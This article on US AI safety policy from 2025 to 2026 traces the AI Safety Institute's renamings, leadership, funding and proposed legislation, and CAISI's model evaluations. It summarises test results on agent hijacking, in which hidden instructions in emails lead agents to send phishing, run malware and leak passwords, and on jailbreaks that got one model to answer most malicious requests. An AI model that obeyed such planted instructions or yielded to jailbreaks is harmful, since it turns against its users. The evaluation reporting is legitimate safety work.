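# AI safety measures kept or added under the second Trump administration

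## What was in place in January 2025, and what the new administration set out to remove

AI safety measures are the rules, tests and research programmes that governments and companies use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. The main US federal measures date from the presidency of Joe Biden, who signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, giving federal agencies dozens of AI tasks. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and promised to remove regulation that slowed the industry. His administration nevertheless kept several inherited measures and loosened others. In 2026 it added some of its own, including a voluntary government review of powerful models before release and an accord with AI companies. Several of the officials in charge had argued for building AI as fast as possible, so the measures the administration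 kept or added are harder to explain than the ones it cut.

### Four measures in force on 19 January 2025

On Biden's last full day in office the federal government had four main measures against serious harm from AI:

- The AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, tested new models by agreement with two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Under Executive Order 14110, developers of the largest models had to report their training plans, security and safety tests to the Commerce Department.
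- A 2024 framework told federally funded scientists to buy custom DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.
- Export controls stopped companies from sending advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China without a licence.

These measures differed considerably in legal force. After Biden's order, the Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory for measurement and standards. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. But it had no power to delay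 a release, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that they did not provide for telling the public about the tests or cover other developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).

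The reporting duty looked stronger on paper. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which Biden's order defined as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company with a model above the threshold had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously.

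The authority for all this came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets a president demand information from industry. Biden had ordered reporting "on an ongoing basis", but by autumn 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, had sent out only one mandatory survey, on 26 January. Its draft rule to turn the survey into quarterly reports appeared in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Under the proposal, a company that had reported once would have had to keep reporting until it no longer met the criteria and had then filed seven quarterly reports without a change.

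The DNA measure was newer still. Laboratories can order genetic material by post, and Biden's order addressed the risk that AI could make misuse of this service more likely. In response, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Suppliers who follow it check the identity of every customer. When an order contains a "sequence of concern", one that could contribute to toxicity or disease, they also check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. OSTP only recommended this to suppliers, but federal agencies would require the researchers they funded to buy from suppliers who complied. According to the health department's preparedness office, on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the requirement also covered benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.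 Buyers without federal funds had no duty under the framework, though OSTP hoped that private funders would adopt the same rule. In September 2024 OSTP gave researchers until April 2025 to comply, so the framework did not yet bind them when Biden left office.

Of the four, only the chip controls had several years of enforcement behind them. BIS issued the first main rule in 2022 and two more in 2023. It made them "interim final" rules, which it could enforce before the public had finished commenting, partly to keep buyers from stockpiling in the meantime, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2024). After the 2022 rule, Nvidia designed slower versions of its chips for China that fell just under the limits. BIS responded in 2023 by counting both a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, according to the Congressional Research Service's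 *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on.

In its last full week the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, one of three AI actions that the law firm Mintz described in *Out with a Bang* (2025). The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could receive advanced chips without a licence. Most other countries faced ceilings on total computing power, though vetted data centres would normally get approval. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse applications unless there was a strong reason to grant them. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It took effect on publication, but most exporters had 120 days to comply, according to BIS's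 *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That gave the new administration until May to decide whether to keep the rule, and it dropped the rule before then.

### What the January orders revoked and what they left

On inauguration day, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, in the *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which rescinded 78 orders and memoranda. The preamble to Trump's order is about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and contains no argument about AI. Because part of Biden's order relied on emergency economic powers, Trump formally reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in March, in a letter from the White House (2025).

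Trump set out his argument about AI three days after the inauguration, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he set a policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance" and called his predecessor's AI policies barriers to innovation. His language was harsher in a December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote that he had revoked an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He credited the 23 January order with the revocation, although the inauguration-day list had already made it.

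The most important part of the 23 January order for individual measures dealt with what agencies had already done under Biden. Trump told three of his advisers to review that work and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way, and he told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever the advisers identified. Actions they did not identify stayed in place. The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI.

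The four measures fared differently in January. The reporting duty lost its basis immediately because the instruction to collect the reports was in the revoked order. The Defense Production Act was unchanged, and neither January order prevents a president from using it to request the same information again. The AI Safety Institute, its two agreements and the DNA framework continued, subject to review. The chip controls rest on export law rather than Biden's AI order, and neither January order mentions them.

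The list of 78 also left out other related Biden actions, including his 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese chips and AI, and two orders from his final week, on cybersecurity and on building AI data centres. Trump replaced the data-centre order on 23 July 2025, according to CounselStack's notes to the US Code. He had also given his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind, including one on AI from October 2024 among those under review.

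### The AI Action Plan

The order of 23 January also gave the administration 180 days to write a plan for reaching AI dominance. The White House published the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July 2025. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser; David Sacks, his special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting as national security adviser. The plan's three pillars cover speeding up innovation, building infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and international diplomacy and security. Most of its proposals are single sentences that name a lead agency and a task, listed under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions".

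America's AI Action Plan aims to set out policy recommendations that the administration "can deliver". The president's order required a plan to be written but did not require anyone to carry it out. An agency that ignores a recommendation breaks no law, and no citizen or company can sue over it.

A recommendation, however firmly worded, is only a statement of intent until the government acts on it. The president can turn it into an executive order, which binds federal agencies, as Biden's order bound the Commerce Department. An agency can use powers Congress has already given it to write a rule that binds companies, as the chip rules bind exporters. Congress can also fund a programme to carry it out, or an agency can attach conditions to its grants, as with the DNA framework.

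Brandie Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, praised the items on research, testing and export enforcement in the administration's AI plan as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. Nonnecke's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes the proposed testing system as "akin to FDA approvals". That overstates the plan's power, because Congress authorized the Food and Drug Administration to keep drugs off the market, and a list of recommendations cannot give any agency similar power over AI models. The plan also leaves the decision whether to release a model openly, for anyone to download and modify, "fundamentally up to the developer".

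### Accelerationists

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with little government restraint. The best-known strand, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter accounts. Its name plays on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much early work on AI catastrophe. In December 2023 Forbes identified one of its founders, who posted as Beff Jezos, as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had brought similar ideas to a much larger audience that October with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that any slowing of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he counted "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. Sacks, also a venture capitalist, brought similar views to the White House, as did Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's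 firm who became a senior adviser on AI policy. Vice President JD Vance, another former investor, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that onerous regulation would paralyse a promising technology and favour companies already in the lead. Few people in government called themselves e/acc, so the word "accelerationist" has to cover investors and officials who shared the policy without joining the movement.

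### Which measures count as safety-related

A measure counts as safety-related here if it could reduce large-scale harm from AI, whatever reason its makers gave for it. Such harm could come from biological weapons, major cyberattacks or AI systems that escape human control, for instance. Judging measures by motive would exclude too much. Officials defend chip controls mainly as a way of staying ahead of China, for example, but the controls also limit who can train the most powerful models. The definition still excludes much of the Action Plan, such as its items on job training and ideological bias in chatbots.

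The administration classes most of these measures as security. The plan puts biosecurity, export controls and the testing of frontier models for national security risks under its pillar on diplomacy and security, and puts research on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, under innovation. The Congressional Research Service saw in Trump's AI orders an "apparent shift" from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protection against outside attack. This is partly right, but the change is less sharp than the new wording suggests. Biden's order also dealt at length with weapons and cyberattacks, and BIS justified its reporting rule largely by the needs of the defence industry, because the Defense Production Act required a defence purpose. The new label may narrow the work or leave it unchanged, and only the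 details of each measure can show which.

Five labels describe what became of each measure by December 2026:

- *Kept*: it still does the same job, with about the same reach and legal force as in January 2025.
- *Renamed*: the body or programme continues under another name. The AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the main case.
- *Weakened*: it still exists, but it covers less, binds fewer people, allows more exceptions or has fewer means.
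- *Added*: it is new since 20 January 2025, and an order, a rule, a signed agreement or a budget stands behind it.
- *Announced but not carried out*: officials recommended or promised it, and no order, rule, money or working programme followed.

A measure can have more than one of the five labels, since an office may be renamed and lose part of its budget in the same year. Measures that the administration removed outright, such as the reporting duty and the Diffusion Rule, have no label.

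## From AI Safety Institute to CAISI: mandate, money and leadership

The Commerce Department founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Throughout, the office has been part of NIST and has tested AI models that companies agree to hand over. The administration narrowed the office's instructions in 2025. The office lost two directors between April and July 2026, while White House officials took closer control of its work.

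### The mission in 2024

In May 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, published the institute's strategy, which Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) described as a guiding document for its operations. The Commerce Department summarized the strategy in two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024), staff would test advanced models for present and emerging risks, write guidelines for such tests and do technical research. Raimondo also wanted the institute to help launch a global scientific network with its counterparts.

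The AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from national security to public safety and individual rights, according to *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) by the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates voluntary standards.

### The renaming of June 2025

The institute's future was uncertain after Trump took office, and it had no part in the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In late May, two sources told reporters that officials were about to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The final name, a few days later, left out "safety".

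Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, had already hinted at what he wanted. At an awards ceremony on 27 May he said that people needed somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it", in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He announced the change on 3 June in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), where he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He then gave the renamed office six tasks, most of them about national security. The main differences from 2024 are these:

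| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Models | Advanced models, by agreement with US developers | The same, plus the AI systems of foreign adversaries |
| Guidance | Guidelines for testing and for safe practice | Guidelines for security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
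| Other countries | A global network of safety institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US dominance of international standards |

Testing and guidance stayed almost unchanged. Public safety and individual rights were dropped as separate headings, which removed the clearest basis for studying harms such as discrimination. The word "demonstrable" may matter more in the long run, because it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model might escape its developers' control than to show that a model helps someone write malware. But Lutnick introduced his list of risks with "such as", so the wording does not exclude work on loss of control.

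Lutnick assigned CAISI the new job of comparing US and adversary systems, tracking the adoption of foreign AI, and looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' products. This gave the office a purpose that opponents of AI regulation could support, because it involved scrutinizing Chinese companies as well as American ones.

The instruction to oppose foreign regulation is an odd fit for a testing laboratory, which benefits from working with its counterparts abroad, but it did not end that work. NIST has since listed a joint exercise by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and measurement practices from an international network for AI measurement and evaluation.

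Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, judged the office's main role "more or less the same". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation also saw the core mission continuing under a new name, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

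The office's later work mostly supports the first reading. Almost a year after the renaming, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had gone on testing models, though many had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration. Carvao had a point about the direction of policy around it, though. In May 2026 NIST also took "safety" out of the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that works with it. The NIST AI Consortium, as it is now called, will concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its work includes promoting American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

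### An office without a statute

No act of Congress establishes CAISI. Its current mandate comes from Lutnick's statement and from recommendations in the AI Action Plan. A later secretary could therefore change its tasks as easily as Lutnick did.

As part of a standards laboratory, CAISI cannot require developers to hand over models or fine companies that refuse to cooperate. It needs companies' consent to access models before release, and since Biden's reporting requirement ended, it cannot rely on mandatory reports of companies' own safety tests.

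### What companies give and what they get

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 covered joint research as well as access. The research was to address how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier ones to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The number of companies with agreements rose from two to five under an administration that had promised to remove obstacles to AI. By then, CAISI had not announced an agreement with Meta, which also develops large models.

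Each company lets CAISI evaluate its models before public release and again afterward. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses every question about nerve agents gives evaluators little evidence of how much it knows or what a user could learn by getting round the refusals. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and specialists from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

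The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. This goes beyond Lutnick's statement, which asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations.

In return, a company gets results it can use to improve its product and a single office to deal with in Washington. It may also learn things it could not find out alone, since its staff cannot normally consult classified information about weapons. The government learns early what new models can do and gets a better idea of how American and foreign developers compare. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released.

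NIST calls any changes that follow a test "voluntary product improvements", so a company could receive a worrying result and launch anyway. The agreements are more useful for informing officials than for stopping a dangerous release, and they do even that only while each company is willing to take part.

CAISI also has other kinds of agreements. One is with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, and provides for evaluating AI during procurement. The government has more leverage in procurement because it can refuse to buy a product. Another agreement covers joint research with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation.

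CAISI soon took down the May announcement. White House officials had told it to do so while they finished an executive order on advanced AI, according to a June story by Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, which the Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The agreements themselves seem to have survived. In July, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all five companies as working with CAISI.

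### Three leaders in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the post for four days. The White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Some officials told Ramkumar that they attributed the dismissal to the administration's feud with the company, which involved Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. In June the feud led the Commerce Department to restrict some of Anthropic's exports temporarily, even though CAISI, the department's own testing office, relied on the company's cooperation.

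Chris Fall took over about a week later. He had been advising the deputy commerce secretary, and before that he had spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. In Trump's first term he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed, without giving a reason, that he had resigned after three months. A department official said the appointment had been interim from the start, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, but NIST had called Fall "CAISI Director" when it announced the May agreements.

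Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the centre's acting head after spending some weeks considering candidates for the permanent post. He was still doing both jobs in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The turnover matters because the agreements are voluntary, so companies have to trust the person who receives their unreleased models. A director also needs enough standing to tell other officials about unwelcome results. Burns's removal may make recruitment harder, because many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Candidates from those companies now have reason to wonder whether their past jobs will count against them.

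### Ten million dollars a year

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 fiscal year. The Associated Press put this at about one-eighth of the annual budget of CAISI's British counterpart. CAISI has the larger job, though, because most of the leading AI developers are in the United States.

The Associated Press called the centre "tiny" and reported that staff had left, but gave no headcount. Hiring may be a weak point, since the people it needs could earn far more in industry.

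Some of the strongest calls for more CAISI funding have come from OpenAI, whose models the centre tests. In June 2026 OpenAI published a policy proposal that asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the unit was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI had an interest in supporting CAISI. Trump's June executive order gives security agencies a larger part in reviewing models, and analysts told Ramkumar that companies might worry about those agencies delaying a release. CAISI is easier for a developer to accept because it is a familiar civilian office with no power to block a launch. OpenAI may still be right about the budget, but its support is weak evidence that CAISI tests models strictly.

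David Sacks, who helped write the Action Plan, warned instead that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whichever office ran it.

### Attempts to put CAISI into law

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials.

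The draft text, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would keep the centre inside NIST and keep its agreements voluntary. The main provisions are:

- The centre could evaluate American and foreign models for risks to national or economic security, in classified and unclassified tests.
- The director would have no power to make rules or enforce them.
- No federal, state or local government could use information that a company supplied to the centre to regulate that company's related activities.
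- The director could publish evaluations but would not have to.
- The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside normal civil service rules, on pay up to the vice president's salary.

The third provision should make companies more willing to share what they know, because it removes the risk that the information will be used against them. But if the centre learned of a serious danger from a company's own files, a state regulator could not act on that information.

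The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 figure but only about a quarter of the British budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap of 15 experts. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured a higher amount and promised to settle it later.

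As drafted, the law would expire five years after enactment, so if it had passed in 2026, it would have lapsed in 2031, within months of the start of the last fiscal year for which it authorised money. It would still have given the centre more security than it has now, because a secretary could not have abolished it or rewritten its duties by press release.

Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte had also been working on a wider draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combined CAISI's statute, which was uncontroversial, with a much more divisive plan to override many state AI laws.

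Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for legislation on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the result uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

New legislation might not favour CAISI. In November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to make pre-release reviews of AI models compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, CAISI's parent department would write the regulations, but developers would have to give access to their models to the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence and code-breaking service.

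### The second renaming and the move towards the White House

Trump started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. His administration uses the term for AI in general, without implying a system beyond human ability. By 30 September NIST had retitled its main AI web page, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*. The centre's new name appeared in a Reuters report on 12 October, so the second renaming most likely happened in the weeks around the end of September. Lutnick gave the centre a new list of tasks with the first renaming, but neither Reuters nor the Associated Press reported a change of mandate with the second.

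Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

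The arrangement that followed seems looser than the plan. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that staff who report to the president's advisers could come under pressure to soften a finding that embarrasses a favoured company or complicates a policy. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that institutions with this much influence should be run by nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objected more broadly that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection,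 privacy and civil rights.

Others told the Associated Press that a place closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for prominence is stronger than the case for money, because distance from the White House had done little to protect CAISI. White House officials had already forced out one director and taken down the May announcement. In June, Cairncross and others told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the new executive order took effect. That order gave CAISI only a consulting role, and a national security memorandum issued the same week left it out of a section on AI threats. Some officials complained to Ramkumar that the order set up a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. Three officials with regular access to Kratsios and Cairncross might be able to prevent some of that.

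The funding argument is weaker because Congress sets the budget. The White House can ask for more money, but the new Democratic majorities may be reluctant to give it to an office that answers to Trump's advisers.

Obernolte's bill would give the centre's director the right to join any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council, while keeping the centre in NIST. This would give the director access without putting the staff under the president's advisers, though it would not guarantee that anyone listened. Outsiders can do little to check whether the critics' fears are justified while the centre's assessments remain unpublished, because they cannot compare what its testers found with what officials say about a model.

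## How CAISI tests models and what it has found

CAISI tests American models that their developers provide, often before release. It also tests foreign models, mainly Chinese, that anyone can download. Almost everything the public knows about its methods comes from its reports on Chinese models. It shares results on American models with their developers and other agencies but has published very few.

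### One evaluation from start to finish

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, so CAISI needed no agreement with the developer. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. To check their set-up, they repeated Z.ai's runs on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) and got matching results.

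American models are harder to test because their developers keep the weights private. The developers also train the models to refuse some requests and add system-level safeguards, such as filters that look for dangerous content. To measure what Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do, CAISI tested them with the system-level safeguards off. To measure how well the safeguards worked, it tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 again in the form the public gets.

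Before a release, the developer supplies the model under the agreements described earlier. Other agencies help with testing through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. Their help matters most for weapons. For instance, the Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff can recognise a dangerous answer that a computer scientist would miss. Other agencies may also lead the classified tests, since NIST's web page on the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists leading unclassified tests as its task.

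The tests of GLM-5.2 fell into three groups:

- *Capability*: hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.
- *Agent security*: whether an outsider can take control of a model while it works through a user's emails, calendar or documents.
- *Safeguards*: how often the model helps with malicious cyber requests or sensitive questions about biology.

One of the hacking benchmarks, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model has up to 300 messages to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for each of 16 milestones on the way. CAISI also limits how much text a model may process on most long tasks, so that no model scores higher just by processing more.

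To combine many benchmarks into one number, CAISI uses a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap that corresponds to about 14 times better odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

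CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well, but it gives each model only one ability score. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that depends on how much weight the testers give each subject. To address this, CAISI weighted every subject equally in its spring report, and in July it also calculated a separate scale for hacking.

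AI agents carry out tasks in many steps. Older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way, Sayash Kapoor, who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, said in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Most of CAISI's published capability scores count tasks solved or stages reached, so they are a better guide to what a model can do than to how it behaves while doing it.

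After testing, the developer may still launch the model unchanged, and the public learns the results only if CAISI or the developer publishes them.

### The first DeepSeek report

Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to study Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish the results. On 30 September 2025 it published its first large comparison, which covered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had become widely popular that January. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

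The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark, but the lead varied widely. According to CAISI's next report, which was on another Chinese model, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 scored 89%.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered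 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

A gap of 94 to 8 is too wide for small differences in set-up to explain. The hijacking ratio is harder to interpret, because hijacking could be 12 times as common and still be rare. It is probably more useful to an ordinary business, though, since a company that installs a DeepSeek agent doesn't want to jailbreak it but may well let it read email. For deliberate misuse, a model's refusals matter less if its weights are public, because people who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards however robust they are, as CAISI noted in its GLM-5.2 assessment.

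CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS, and DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The increase is so large partly because few people had downloaded them before R1.

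NIST announced that one American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less, on average across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. CAISI matched the two models by performance rather than size, which is sensible because buyers care what it costs to get a job done. But the comparison included only one American model, so it doesn't show that American AI is cheaper in general.

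Lutnick went further than the evidence when he announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. The hijacking results partly support his warning. The capability results do not, because a lead in hacking skill is both a commercial advantage and a safety problem. If V3.1 was much worse than GPT-5 at breaking into computers, it was also less useful to criminals. CAISI listed V3.1's weaker hacking among DeepSeek's shortcomings, which makes sense in a report on competition but not in one on misuse.

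### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI's second DeepSeek report, published on 1 May 2026, was narrower. CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, and published no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship. The scores, with the overall rating from item response theory in the last row, were:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
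|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% (estimate) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% |
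| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall rating | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

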